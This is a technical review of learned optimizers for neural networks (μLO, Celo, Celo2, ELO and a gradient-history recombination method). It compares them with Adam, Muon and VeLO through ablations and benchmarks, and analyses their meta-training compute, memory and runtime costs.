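VeLO's makers relied on a huge meta-training run. Since 2024, a group of researchers around Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, has instead meta-trained optimizers on tiny tasks for 4.5 to 100 GPU-hours, building in by hand much of what VeLO had to learn. Eugene Belilovsky of Concordia University worked on all four of the group's designs covered here (μLO, Celo, Celo2 and ELO). Every result below comes from an optimizer's own makers or from a team that shares a member with them.

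These optimizers combine learned and hand-designed parts, so a win over Adam could be due to either or both. Their developers' ablation experiments, which remove or replace one part at a time, help separate these effects.

### μLO: updates that stay in scale as networks widen

An update rule that works on a narrow network can fail on a wide one. If a unit has n inputs of size 1 and random starting weights with a typical size of 1/√n, the products of inputs and weights partly cancel, and their sum has a size of about 1 whatever n is. But a training step moves the weights so that their effects on the unit's output add up. If every weight moves by 0.001, the output changes by 0.128 when n is 128 and by 8.2 when n is 8,192, which is much larger than the original output. A rule that moves each weight by 0.128/n changes the output by 0.128 at both widths.

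The Maximal Update Parametrization, or μP, applies this idea to a whole network. Other researchers had developed it so that an SGD or Adam learning rate tuned on a small model would also suit a wide one. Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2024), in *Train Small, Generalize Large*, saw that meta-generalization poses the same problem, since θ has to carry over from small models to wide ones just as a learning rate does. Their optimizers, called μLOs, need three changes:

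- The starting weights have a variance of 1/n in the input and hidden layers, and of 1 in the output layer.
- The model multiplies the result of its output layer by 1/n.
- In hidden layers, the optimizer divides its update by n.

For a hidden layer, the per-weight rule becomes:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (1/n) · 0.001 · d · exp(0.001 m)

Here d and m are the small network's two outputs for each weight. The team applied the changes to VeLO's design and to a simpler one, a single small network that runs on every weight. They also proved that the changes are sufficient, but the proof covers only the first training step and an optimizer whose only input is the gradient.

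Meta-training used one kind of task, classifying ImageNet images with a fully connected network, at widths of 128, 512 and 1,024, with runs of 1,000 steps. An optimizer meta-trained only at width 128 did worse on wide models and in runs of 5,000 steps.

The tests covered 32 combinations of task and width, with five random seeds each. They included image classifiers, Vision Transformers and small language models. The hand-designed rivals were AdamW and μAdam, which is Adam with μP scaling. The team tuned both separately for each kind of task, at width 1,024, over more than 500 combinations of settings. It also meta-trained both learned designs without μP, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the scaling from the effect of learning. These are the average ranks among the six optimizers on the widest models after 5,000 steps, where 1 would mean the lowest training loss on every task:

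| Update rule | Usual scaling | μP scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 3.8 (AdamW) | 2.6 (μAdam) |
| Learned, one small network | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| Learned, VeLO's design | 5.8 | 2.0 |

Most of the improvement came from the hand-derived scaling, which raised both learned optimizers more than three places in the ranking. Without it, they ranked below AdamW and typically diverged or made little progress on the widest models. The learned part accounts for the remaining lead over μAdam, which was one place for the simpler design. That lead was only 0.2 places after 1,000 steps, the run length for which the team had tuned μAdam.

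Ranks don't show how large each win was. Three of the five kinds of task were fully connected image classifiers, like the tasks the μLOs were trained on. On the widest Vision Transformer and language model, the μLOs beat or nearly matched the best hand-designed optimizer. All of these comparisons use training loss.

The μLOs also trained networks with 16 layers, compared with 3 in their practice tasks, and ran stably for 25,000 steps, 25 times their practice length. In the same long runs, the learned optimizers without μP made no progress, became unstable, or diverged after 8,000 steps. The theory behind μP covers only width, so it does not predict these gains. Thérien's team suspects that μP helps by keeping the signals inside the network steadier. The largest classifiers tested were 8,192 units wide, and the largest Transformers were 3,072.

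### Celo: a learned rule and a learned schedule

Celo, short for "compute-efficient learned optimizer", uses two networks. A small one runs on every weight and outputs d and m, which determine a proposed move. As in VeLO, this move is proportional to the overall size of the weight's tensor. An LSTM with 64 units then runs once per step for the entire model, whereas VeLO runs its LSTM once per tensor. Celo's LSTM receives the fraction of the run completed and the recent course of the loss, and outputs a number o. The optimizer multiplies every proposed move by η = α · exp(o), where α is a constant.

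The team first meta-trained the small network without any schedule, then froze it and meta-trained the LSTM to control the step size.

The practice tasks were to classify images from four datasets (handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and small colour photographs), shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels. The model always had one hidden layer of 32 units and only a few thousand weights. Runs lasted up to 2,000 steps. As in VeLO's training, the team rescaled the model's weights at random, here by factors between 0.001 and 1,000.

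For the tests, *Celo* uses 17 of the 83 tasks in VeLO's benchmark, with three seeds each, and scores each run against Adam:

final-loss score = best Adam loss / the optimizer's loss

speedup score = 2,000 / the steps the optimizer needs to reach Adam's best final loss

A run that never reaches Adam's loss gets a speedup of zero. The overall score discards the top and bottom quarter of the runs and averages the rest. For scores of 0.5, 1.1, 1.3 and 6, the plain average is 2.2, but the trimmed one is 1.2. Trimming stops one lucky run from dominating the average, but it also hides failures, which are common with learned optimizers. The team therefore also reports the average shortfall below Adam, which counts any win as zero. Celo's shortfall in final loss was 0.01, so it rarely did worse than a tuned Adam. Its shortfall in speedup was 0.14, the same as if 7 of the 51 runs had never reached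 Adam's loss and all the others had.

Celo scored higher than all 15 hand-designed optimizers, including NAdamW with 1,000 trials per task. It also beat four learned designs that the team meta-trained on the same four tasks:

| Learned design | Final loss | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Celo | 1.20 | 1.86 |
| One small network for every weight | 1.05 | 1.30 |
| VeLO's design, reduced in size | 1.00 | 0.81 |
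| LSTM for each tensor plus a small network (2020) | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| LSTM that adjusts Adam's settings | 0.67 | 0.00 |

The VeLO in this table has an LSTM of 64 units instead of 512, and it was trained on four tasks instead of the original's vast collection. The table shows that Celo's design makes better use of limited training compute, but not that Celo beats the VeLO that Google released. Moudgil and colleagues later wrote that designs like Celo, which take little compute to train, perform somewhat worse than VeLO. The test runs were also no longer than the longest runs used to train the optimizers.

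The ablations give the learned parts more credit here than in μLO:

| Update rule | Without the learned schedule | With the learned schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 (best trial) | 1.06 |
| Celo's small network | 0.99 | 1.20 |

The best Adam trial scores 1 by definition, so Celo's small network did about as well without any trials as Adam did with the best of 14 learning rates. The schedule helped the learned network far more than it helped Adam. The table doesn't include Adam with a well-tuned hand-designed schedule, and NAdamW is again the closest substitute.

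The learned parts also depended on choices people made. Meta-training both networks at once gave a score of 0.89 because the optimizer overfitted to the four practice tasks. Removing the random rescaling lowered the score to 1.07, as did replacing exp(o) with a linear function. Most of the benefit of rescaling came from using it while training the small network.

### Celo2: a learned proposal inside Muon's frame

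The learned schedule was also Celo's weak point. Moudgil and colleagues blame it for Celo's failure on large models, and Celo2 has none, so the user chooses a learning rate and a schedule as with AdamW. One step of Celo2 goes like this:

1. The optimizer updates its running statistics. For every weight, it keeps the same three averages of the gradient as VeLO, and one average of the squared gradient, with a decay rate of 0.95. For every matrix, it also averages the squared gradient along each row and each column.
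2. For each tensor, it assembles these statistics, together with the gradient and the weights themselves, as inputs to the network. It divides each input by its root mean square over the tensor, so the network receives the pattern of the values but not their scale.
3. A small network with two hidden layers of eight units runs on each weight and outputs one number, the proposed update.
4. The optimizer orthogonalizes the matrix of proposals with five Newton-Schulz rounds, using the same coefficients as Muon.
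5. It divides the result by its root mean square, so that a typical entry has size 1.
6. It subtracts η times the result from the weights, along with a decoupled weight decay. The user sets η and the decay.

The algorithm uses this method only for matrices and uses Adam for biases, scaling factors and embeddings. A lighter version, Celo2-base, skips the orthogonalization and uses the learned network for all parameters.

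Step 5 divides the network's proposals by their root mean square, so the network does not control the overall scale of the update. Proposals of 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and 0 have a root mean square of 0.187 and become 1.60, −0.53, 1.07 and 0. Proposals a thousand times as large would give the same four numbers. The network therefore cannot make the updates to a large model explode, as it could if the optimizer used its raw output. It also receives neither the loss nor the step number, so a long run cannot give it a step number beyond those it saw in its own training. Both restrictions are human design choices, and they probably explain much of Celo2's stability.

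Steps 4 to 6 are almost exactly Muon. Dividing by the root mean square has the same effect as the factor √max(A, B) that Liu and colleagues added to Muon. The remaining differences are that Liu and colleagues also multiply by 0.2, and that Muon orthogonalizes a momentum average while Celo2 orthogonalizes the network's proposal. Since orthogonalization pushes all the singular values to around 1, the network can influence essentially only the directions of a matrix's update.

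Meta-training used the same four image datasets and the same tiny classifier as Celo, with runs of 100 to 2,000 steps, and took 4.5 GPU-hours.

#### Tests on large models

Moudgil's team trained language models of 30 million, 124 million and 1.3 billion parameters on web text. They tried seven learning rates and three weight decays for Celo2. For AdamW, they started from settings that other researchers had found with larger searches, and tuned the weight decay further. VeLO ran with its usual automatic settings.

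Celo2 trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model stably. This run used ten tokens per parameter, half as many as the smaller runs. The team describes Celo2 as competitive with AdamW in one passage and better in another, which suggests that any advantage is small. The result is still an advance on VeLO, which failed at this size although its meta-training used far more compute.

Celo2's results depended partly on the user tuning its learning rate. The best rate was 0.000464 at 30 million parameters, 0.0002 at 124 million and 0.00002 at 1.3 billion, a 23-fold drop. AdamW's best rate fell about a hundredfold over the same range, so Celo2 is no worse in this respect. But a learned optimizer that needs a new search at each model size loses the advantage promised for VeLO, training without tuning.

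The longest test was a Vision Transformer trained on ImageNet for 50,000 steps, 25 times the longest run Celo2 was trained on. Celo2 reached VeLO's final validation loss in about half the steps, even though VeLO had been trained on runs of up to 200,000 steps, on Vision Transformers and on ImageNet. Celo2 also beat a tuned AdamW. The test is better evidence of speed than of final model quality, because all the optimizers began to overfit when validation accuracy reached about 66%. Celo2 also had an easier task than an optimizer that has to plan its own schedule, because the user's schedule accounted for the run's length.

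In reinforcement learning, Celo2 did about as well as a tuned AdamW on three Atari games, while VeLO stalled at much lower scores. The team describes this as a test without further training. They did not train θ further, but they did tune Celo2's learning rate separately for each game.

#### The comparison with Muon

Since Celo2 differs from Muon mainly in the matrix that it orthogonalizes, a race between them comes close to an ablation of the learned network. The team ran it on the 124-million-parameter language model:

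| Optimizer | Final validation loss |
|---|---|
| Celo2 with Muon's multiplier of 0.2 | 3.35588 |
| Muon | 3.35636 |
| Celo2, default | 3.36785 |

The best version of Celo2 had a loss 0.00048 (0.014%) lower than Muon's, which is too small to count as a win without repeated runs to show how much the loss varies by chance. The hand-chosen multiplier lowered Celo2's loss by 0.012, about 25 times as much. It changes how far the matrices move relative to the embeddings, which Adam updates at the full learning rate. The team also reports that both versions of Celo2 had a lower loss than Muon for most of the run.

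It is unclear exactly which learning rates the team tried for Muon. The team says it tried ten, but it lists only seven, and the list omits 0.01, the one it reports as best.

On this evidence, the learned network was about as useful as a plain momentum average, a respectable result for a network with eight units per layer that was meta-trained only on 8 × 8 images. The team expects that further meta-training on language models could improve it, but has not tested this.

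#### What the ablations changed

The team tested its design choices on the 30-million-parameter language model, using Celo2-base, which reached a validation loss of 3.812 with the chosen settings:

| Choice | Loss with the alternatives |
|---|---|
| Random rescaling of practice weights | 4.417 without it |
| Eight units per hidden layer | 4.128 with 4 units, 3.857 with 16, 3.869 with 32 |
| Rescaled output, in meta-training and in use | 3.961 without it, 3.992 if added only in use |
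| One output, d | 3.900 with the multiplier exp(0.001 m) |
| Decay rate of 0.95 for squared gradients | 3.922 with 0.9, 3.865 with 0.99, 3.893 with 0.999 |

A larger learned network did not help, perhaps because there is little more to learn from four tiny tasks. The biggest improvement came from random rescaling, a change to meta-training rather than to the update rule. In a separate test at 124 million parameters, orthogonalization and using Adam for the one-dimensional parameters each lowered the loss further. Both helped even when added after meta-training, and helped more when included during it.

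These ablations also affect how to read the language-model results. The network was meta-trained without text, but the researchers chose its size, inputs and output by checking which version trained a language model best, so the design was in effect fitted to language modelling.

### ELO: practising the late part of a run

Every practice run in Celo2's meta-training started from random weights. Run lengths were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 100 to 2,000 steps, so every run included the first 100 steps but only 23% reached step 1,000. Most of the computation therefore went into the start of training, which the optimizer soon handled well, and the optimizer got little practice on later steps, where errors had built up. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) introduces ELO, a meta-training procedure that aims to correct this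 without changing the optimizer's design.

Its first component is a resume buffer. After each practice run, the procedure stores the model's weights and the optimizer's memory from the step with the lowest loss, just before the run stalled or went wrong. The next run starts from this stored state with a probability of 0.8, and from random weights otherwise. For example, if a fresh run of 1,500 steps has its lowest loss at step 1,200, the next run may continue from there for another 1,800 steps, to step 3,000. The best point of that run then replaces the stored one.

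When the probability of resuming is 0.8, an average of four resumed runs follow each fresh one. Meta-training can therefore extend far into training, although no single run is longer than 2,000 steps. In trials, the furthest step reached was 5,153 with a probability of 0.1 and 91,221 with 0.9. The buffer also stores the running totals that persistent evolution strategies need, which keeps the gradient estimate unbiased.

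The buffer on its own made meta-training unstable. It sent the optimizer into difficult late stages before it could make sensible updates, so the meta-gradients became large and noisy. The team's remedy was an expert, a hand-designed optimizer for the learned one to imitate at first. At every inner step, both compute an update from the same state, and the model moves by a mixture of the two:

new weights = (1 − α) × expert's result + α × learned optimizer's result

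meta-loss = (1 − α) × imitation loss + α × task loss

The share α rises steadily from 0 at the start of meta-training to 1 at the end. A quarter of the way through, the expert supplies 75% of each move, and imitation makes up 75% of the meta-loss. By the end, only the task loss counts, so the learned optimizer is free to become better than its expert. The imitation loss treats direction and length separately:

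imitation loss = 0.7 × (1 − cosine of the angle between the updates) + 0.3 × |difference in their lengths|

If the expert's update is (3, 4) and the learned one is (4, 3), both have length 5 and their cosine is 0.96, so the loss is 0.7 × (1 − 0.96) = 0.028. Weighting length and direction separately gave better results than ordinary squared error, and matching the direction mattered more than matching the length.

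#### Image classifiers

Huang and colleagues applied ELO to two designs, Celo2 and small_fc, a single small network that runs on every weight and has no orthogonalization. Both practised on the same four tiny tasks as Celo2, for less than 7 GPU-hours. The team then trained two standard image classifiers on ImageNet for 50,000 steps, with three seeds, and tuned the learning rate, weight decay and strength of data augmentation for each optimizer. These are the validation accuracies in percent:

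| Optimizer | ResNet-50 | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.81 | 74.03 |
| small_fc | 65.31 | 32.10 |
| small_fc with ELO | 74.08 | 75.15 |
| Celo2 | 75.76 | 75.86 |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.11 | 76.42 |

ELO took small_fc from useless on the Vision Transformer to slightly better than AdamW, though small_fc still trailed AdamW on the ResNet. ELO improved Celo2 by only about half a percentage point, and most of Celo2's lead over AdamW on the Vision Transformer existed without it. The test did not include Muon.

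The learned optimizers also needed stronger data augmentation than AdamW to reach these accuracies. With the augmentation that suited AdamW, they tended to overfit, a weakness also seen in VeLO.

#### Language models

On web text, Celo2 with ELO reached a lower validation loss than AdamW, Muon and plain Celo2 at both 30 million and 124 million parameters. At 1.3 billion parameters, Muon had the lowest loss, though Celo2 with ELO still did clearly better than plain Celo2.

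The change at 1.3 billion parameters is most likely due to model size, since that model was about ten times larger than the one at 124 million. The batches and text passages also grew. Run length cannot explain the change, because the two runs had nearly the same number of steps (19,274 and 19,074). The team observes that its optimizers carry over across model scales less well than strong hand-designed ones. It attributes part of the problem to the small meta-training set and proposes combining ELO with μP, the scaling used in μLO.

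Another reason to give the 1.3-billion result more weight than the two wins is that both wins over Muon came on models used to select the optimizer's settings. Huang's team chose the buffer's probability of 0.8 because it gave the best validation loss on the 124-million-parameter language model, and picked the expert for each design by its results on the 30-million-parameter one. The 1.3-billion run, where the optimizer lost to Muon, played no part in either choice. The team searched for the probability mainly with small_fc, which reduces the advantage this gave the optimizer, but the 124-million run was still not an independent test.

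In the ablations, again on the 30-million-parameter model, most of the improvement came from imitating the expert. Imitation alone stabilized meta-training and substantially improved the results, while the buffer alone gave poor results. Using both worked best, and their lead grew late in the run. The best expert for small_fc was Adam. For Celo2 it was Muon, probably because Celo2 already contains Muon's orthogonalization and can copy its updates.

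Celo2 with ELO draws heavily on Muon, which supplies both the structure around the learned network and the updates it first learns to copy. Imitation alone could at best have matched Muon, so the small lead over Muon at 30 and 124 million parameters must come from something else. The obvious candidate is the final part of meta-training, when the network is trained only on the task loss, but Huang and colleagues did not test how much that part adds on its own.

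### Recombining the gradient history

In October 2026, a team at KAIST, a university in South Korea, published a learned optimizer that does not compute a separate update for every weight. Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, divide the model into groups of at most 256 weights. For each group, the optimizer stores averages of past gradients over separate stretches of time, and its network chooses how much of each average goes into the next update:

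update of a group = −(α₁S₁ + α₂S₂ + … + α_H S_H)

Here Sₕ is the average in slot h, and αₕ is a single number that all the weights in the group share. The slots cover stretches of up to 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on, and older gradients pass from slot to slot much as digits carry in a binary counter. With three slots, the contents change like this:

| After step | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
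| 5 | gradient 5 | average of 3 and 4 | average of 1 and 2 |
| 6 | gradient 6 | gradient 5 | average of 1 to 4 |
| 7 | gradient 7 | average of 5 and 6 | average of 1 to 4 |
| 8 | gradient 8 | gradient 7 | average of 5 and 6 |

Ordinary momentum also combines old gradients, but it fixes their relative weights in advance. The network can instead give more weight to an older stretch. Because the stretches double in length, 17 slots cover 131,071 steps.

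The network has 37,389 parameters. For each slot, it receives a summary of the stored gradient and the current weights, such as their sizes, a histogram and how well they align. An attention mechanism compares the slots and outputs nonnegative shares that sum to 1. The network also outputs a scale between 0 and 2 for the group, and each coefficient is a share multiplied by that scale.

Meta-training took 0.87 GPU-hours and 64 updates of θ. The practice models were four networks with between 2,142 and 8,450 weights: a fully connected classifier, a small convolutional network, a small residual network and a very small Vision Transformer. Each practice run lasted 160 steps, and the team differentiated directly through 20-step segments instead of using evolution strategies. The meta-loss was the relative change in held-out loss, summed over each segment.

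The tests went up to 100,000 steps, with models that the optimizer had not practised on:

| Task | Learned | Adam | SGD with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Tiny, masked words (loss) | 3.463 | 3.810 | 6.222 |
| GPT-Tiny, next word (loss) | 4.250 | 4.268 | 4.686 |
| Vision Transformer, small photographs (final accuracy) | 31.74% | 27.95% | 31.22% |
| Graph networks, mean of nine tests (accuracy) | 76.5% | 73.8% | 73.0% |

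The learned optimizer stayed stable over 100,000 steps after practice runs of 160, which is impressive. The comparison with hand-designed optimizers is much weaker evidence, because each of those ran with one fixed learning rate, no schedule, no weight decay and no tuning. Choi and colleagues chose this setup to imitate a user who lacks the resources to tune. However, the models were small, with just two layers in the language models, so even that user could run Adam once at each of a few learning rates. On the Vision Transformer, SGD with momentum almost equalled the learned optimizer at the end of training, and beat it by 32.54% to 31.13% when the team picked each run's checkpoint by validation loss.

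The optimizer's formula suggests why fixed learning rates put SGD at a disadvantage. Since the coefficients add up to the scale, the learned rule works like SGD with flexible momentum and a learning rate that can go as high as 2, while SGD's rate was 0.01. On Cora, a small dataset of linked scientific papers, a graph model trained with SGD for 100 steps reached 31.8% accuracy. Adding momentum of 0.9, which multiplies a steady gradient by up to ten, raised this to 74.9%. A higher learning rate would probably have helped plain SGD about as much, which might have made the learned optimizer's 81.7% less remarkable.

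On the language models, Adam also did part of the learned optimizer's work. The results above come from a split in which Adam updated the embeddings and the output layer. The team tried other splits with the same trained network, and measured the final validation loss:

| Tensors that the learned optimizer updates | BERT-Tiny | GPT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.889 | 4.299 |
| All except the embeddings and output layer | 3.463 | 4.250 |
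| Only the embeddings and output layer | 3.484 | 4.309 |
| None (Adam updates everything) | about 3.81 | 4.268 |

When the learned optimizer updated every parameter, it did worse than untuned Adam on both models. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, much as Muon and Celo2 do better when Adam updates the embeddings. On BERT-Tiny, the gain also depended on keeping a very long history. With only six slots, which cover 63 steps, the loss was 3.824, slightly worse than Adam's. The longer history takes more than eight times as much memory as Adam's averages.

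## What learned optimizers cost to train and to run

A learned optimizer needs compute for meta-training and again at every step of every model it trains. Meta-training compute fell by a factor of several hundred thousand between VeLO in 2022 and the Montreal designs of 2026 that used the least.

| Optimizer | Meta-training compute | VeLO's compute as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| VeLO | about 4,000 TPU-months (2.9 million TPU-hours) | 1 |
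| μLO | about 100 GPU-hours | 29,000 |
| Celo | 24 GPU-hours | 120,000 |
| ELO | under 7 GPU-hours | over 400,000 |
| Celo2 | 4.5 GPU-hours | 650,000 |

The last column compares hours on different chips (an Nvidia L40S for Celo2 and H100s for ELO), so it is useful mainly for order-of-magnitude comparisons. VeLO's total is also a round number. Metz and colleagues used between 1,000 and 4,000 chips for about four weeks, or between 900 and 3,700 TPU-months.

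The smaller figures probably cover a single meta-training run and leave out development. Moudgil and colleagues compared Celo2's default design with about a dozen alternatives. If each alternative also took 4.5 GPU-hours, the whole comparison took around 60. Huang and colleagues tried three learning rates for meta-training, which would bring ELO to about 20 GPU-hours per design. Both totals are still tiny compared with VeLO's.

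### VeLO's compute against GPT-3's

Moudgil and colleagues estimate that training VeLO took about ten times as much compute as training GPT-3. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3.15 × 10²³ operations, at the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

VeLO's side of the comparison depends on the chip. A TPU-month is about 2.63 million seconds, so 4,000 of them give 1.05 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, to be multiplied by the chip's speed:

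| Chip assumed | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | VeLO / GPT-3 at peak speed | VeLO / GPT-3 at 30% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 46 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| TPU v3 | 123 | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| TPU v4 | 275 | 9.2 | 2.8 |

The estimate of ten holds only if the newest of these chips ran at peak speed throughout. TPU v3 is a more natural assumption, since Metz and colleagues timed VeLO's update steps on it. The 30% column is included because training rarely gets close to a chip's peak speed, and the GPT-3 figure counts operations actually performed. The 30% rate is a guess. On these assumptions, training VeLO took roughly as much compute as training GPT-3 once, or a few times, which is still extraordinary for an optimizer.

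### Why meta-training takes so much

Metz and colleagues say that learning an update rule takes around 100 million times more compute than most supervised learning. It takes this much because each training example for a learned optimizer is a whole training run.

In one phase of VeLO's meta-training, each update to the learned optimizer's weights, θ, drew on 40,960 tasks. Evolution strategies need two runs per task, and a typical run is 2,000 steps, so one update to θ takes roughly 40,960 × 2 × 2,000, or 164 million, training steps, whereas an ordinary network needs one step per update. Each of the steps in meta-training takes little compute because the practice models are small.

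Celo2 reduced its meta-training compute by taking fewer inner steps. It updated θ 100,000 times, each time after 50 inner steps on each of eight tasks, for a total of 40 million inner steps, or 80 million if each task needs a pair of runs. Its entire meta-training therefore took fewer inner steps than one of those VeLO updates, and its practice models were smaller.

### Recovering the cost

Meta-training pays for itself if the optimizer saves enough compute later. The sum is simple:

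training needed to break even = cost of meta-training / share of compute saved

Training VeLO took 4,000 TPU-months. If it saved 10% of the compute in later training, it would break even after 40,000 TPU-months of that training, or 3,300 chips running for a year. The break-even point would be 80,000 TPU-months at a 5% saving and about 13,000 at 30%. Google has already trained VeLO and released it for free, so this calculation matters more for deciding whether to fund a successor than for deciding whether to use VeLO.

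Training counts towards the 40,000 TPU-months only if VeLO's saving holds for it. VeLO's clearest wins came on benchmark tasks that take less than an hour on one chip. A 10% saving on such a task is less than six minutes, so it would take at least 29 million runs to recover the compute used to train VeLO. Most training compute goes into much larger models, and VeLO began to fall behind at around 500 million parameters.

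There is some evidence of a gain in between. The team behind *PyLO*, a software library presented at the MLSys conference in 2026, used VeLO to train a language model with 355 million parameters. It reached a loss of 2.89, against 2.91 for Adam with a cosine schedule. On a Vision Transformer with 86 million parameters, VeLO reached about 78.4% validation accuracy and Adam 77.2%. But these are better models for the same number of steps, and saving compute would mean training for fewer steps and settling for Adam's result. (The team shares members with those that made μLO, Celo and ELO, though VeLO is not its own optimizer.)

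### What a failed run does to the sum

Suppose a company uses a learned optimizer for a run of 1,000 TPU-months, and the run diverges so late that all of it is lost. Repeating it with AdamW takes another 1,000 TPU-months. If the learned optimizer saves 10% per run, the company needs ten successful runs of the same size to make up for the loss, which adds 10,000 TPU-months to the 40,000.

If failures happen at a steady rate, the average saving per run, as a share of the run's cost, is:

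(1 − p) × s − p × f

Here p is the probability of failure, s is the saving on a successful run, and f is the share of the run that has passed when it fails. With s = 10% and f = 1:

| Share of runs that fail | Average saving | TPU-months needed to recover VeLO's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 40,000 |
| 2% | 7.8% | 51,000 |
| 5% | 4.5% | 89,000 |
| 10% | −1% | Never |

The saving disappears when p reaches s / (s + f), which is one run in eleven here. Early failures do less damage. In the *PyLO* experiments, a μLO meta-trained on runs of 1,000 steps diverged after 65,000 of the Vision Transformer's 150,000 steps. If failures came at that point (f = 0.43), the saving would disappear only when almost one run in five failed. Checkpoints would limit the damage further, since a team could return to the last good one and continue with a different optimizer.

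Adding a hand-designed cosine learning-rate schedule also let that μLO complete all 150,000 steps. It reached 71% accuracy, well below Adam's 77.2%. The team had to search for the schedule's peak learning rate, which brought back some of the tuning that learned optimizers are supposed to remove.

Learned optimizers that need little compute for meta-training can recover it quickly. If Celo2 saves 10% of training compute, it recovers its 4.5 GPU-hours of meta-training after 45 GPU-hours of training. However, a single failed run of 1,000 GPU-hours wastes as much compute as about 220 meta-trainings. Users therefore need to know how often the optimizer fails, which takes a lot of compute to measure.

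To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in eleven, the rate at which the saving vanishes, a user needs 32 runs in a row without a failure. An optimizer that fails one run in eleven has just under a 5% chance of doing that (0.909^32). If each run takes 1,000 GPU-hours, the test uses 32,000, about 7,000 times as much as meta-training Celo2. The test also assumes that its runs resemble the ones the user cares about, so 32 successes at 100 million parameters would be weak evidence about the failure rate at 100 billion.

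### Memory for each weight

Adam stores three numbers per weight, the weight and two running averages. Celo2 stores about five, the weight and four averages. In 32-bit numbers, a model with 1.3 billion weights needs 15.6 gigabytes with Adam and 26 gigabytes with Celo2, not counting gradients and activations. Muon needs less memory than either for the matrices it updates because it keeps only one average per weight.

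Lower precision would reduce these amounts. Metz and colleagues stored VeLO's averages as 32-bit numbers but expect that fewer bits would be enough. Moudgil's team trained a Vision Transformer in a 16-bit format without instability, but left a thorough study for later.

A learned optimizer can also need a lot of temporary memory. A straightforward program stores all of the small network's inputs for every weight before running the network. Each weight has about 39 inputs in small_fc (the plain one-network design that μLO and ELO also use) and about 30 in VeLO. For one matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, small_fc's inputs fill 10.5 gigabytes. The original JAX code ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte GPU when the model reached about a billion parameters.

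*PyLO* avoids this by computing the inputs twice instead of storing them. The first pass computes each weight's inputs and adds their squares to a short list of totals. The second pass computes the inputs again, scales them by those totals, runs the small network and writes the new weight immediately. The extra arithmetic adds little time because the slow part was moving numbers to and from the GPU's main memory. On a layer of a million weights, the update time fell from 8.2 to 1.0 milliseconds for small_fc and from 5.8 to 0.8 milliseconds for VeLO.

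### Time for each step

Metz and colleagues describe an optimizer's time per step as a fixed amount plus an amount for each weight. On a TPU v3, VeLO took 1.58 nanoseconds per weight, 46 times as long as SGD, which took 0.034. The fixed part, which includes running the LSTM once per tensor, takes most of the time only when there are fewer than about a million weights.

A factor of 46 sounds prohibitive, but SGD's update is a minute part of a training step. Most of the time goes into running the batch through the model and computing the gradients. That work grows with both the model and the batch, whereas the optimizer's work grows only with the model. *PyLO* gives full step times on a single A100 GPU, from which these ratios follow:

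| Model | Parameters | Time per step with small_fc (AdamW = 1) | Time per step with VeLO (AdamW = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, small | 22 million | 2.96 | 4.70 |
| Vision Transformer, base | 87 million | 2.56 | 2.78 |
| Vision Transformer, large | 304 million | 2.49 | 2.31 |
| Language model | 125 million | 1.52 | 1.58 |
| Language model | 356 million | 1.49 | 1.43 |
| Language model | 913 million | 1.46 | 1.28 |

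VeLO's relative overhead falls quickly as models grow because the fixed part is spread over more weights. small_fc has almost no fixed overhead, so its relative overhead soon levels off, and a larger model alone would not make it low.

Larger batches reduce the relative overhead of both designs. The batches in the table are small, with 32 images for the Vision Transformers and four passages for the language models. For the base Vision Transformer, the forward and backward passes took 56 milliseconds and VeLO's update took 113. If the time for those passes grew in proportion to the batch, they would take 890 milliseconds for 512 images, and VeLO's whole step would take only 12% longer than AdamW's.

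Splitting the update between chips reduces the overhead further. In ordinary data-parallel training, every GPU holds the full model and repeats the same update. The *PyLO* team instead had each of four H100s update a share of the tensors and send the results to the others. These are the step times in milliseconds for a language model with 125 million parameters:

| Optimizer | Every GPU repeats the update | GPUs share the update | Extra time over Adam when sharing |
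|---|---|---|---|
| small_fc | 136.5 | 104.7 | 9% |
| VeLO | 127.7 | 108.7 | 13% |
| Muon | 106.9 | 98.1 | 2% |
| Adam | 99.9 | 95.9 | |

The extra time is a small share of training on a very large model. Metz and colleagues estimated that VeLO would add roughly 2% to the training time of PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. Spread over 3,072 chips, PaLM has 176 million weights per chip. VeLO would need about 0.3 seconds to update them, and a PaLM training step took 17.6 seconds. The estimate is rough because it combines VeLO's speed on a TPU v3 with PaLM's on a TPU v4. It also applies to a model more than sixty times the size of the one on which VeLO was already unstable. In their own experiments, the overhead ranged from almost nothing to twice the training time, and they attribute it mostly to inefficient software.

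A Celo2 step takes about 1.3 times as long as an Adam step. Moudgil and colleagues attribute the increase to the Newton-Schulz iterations and report that Celo2-base, which skips them, runs as fast as Adam. The learned network therefore adds almost no time in their setup.

If an optimizer cuts the number of steps by a fraction r and makes each step a fraction h longer, it saves a fraction 1 − (1 − r)(1 + h) of the training time. With 10% fewer steps, the saving is 8.2% at the 2% overhead estimated for PaLM and 1.9% at small_fc's 9% overhead. At a 1.9% saving, recovering 4,000 TPU-months would take about 210,000 TPU-months of training. At VeLO's 13% overhead, a run with 10% fewer steps takes longer than it would with Adam. At a step time 1.3 times Adam's, Celo2 has to reach the same loss in 23% fewer steps to finish at the same time.

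### What tuning the rival costs

The strongest economic argument for a learned optimizer is that it replaces a hyperparameter search. Metz and colleagues compared VeLO with optimizers tuned by searches of 15 and 1,000 trials. On a task that takes an hour on one chip, those searches use 15 and 1,000 chip-hours. VeLO's meta-training used as much compute as running the 15-trial search on about 195,000 such tasks, or the 1,000-trial search on about 2,900.

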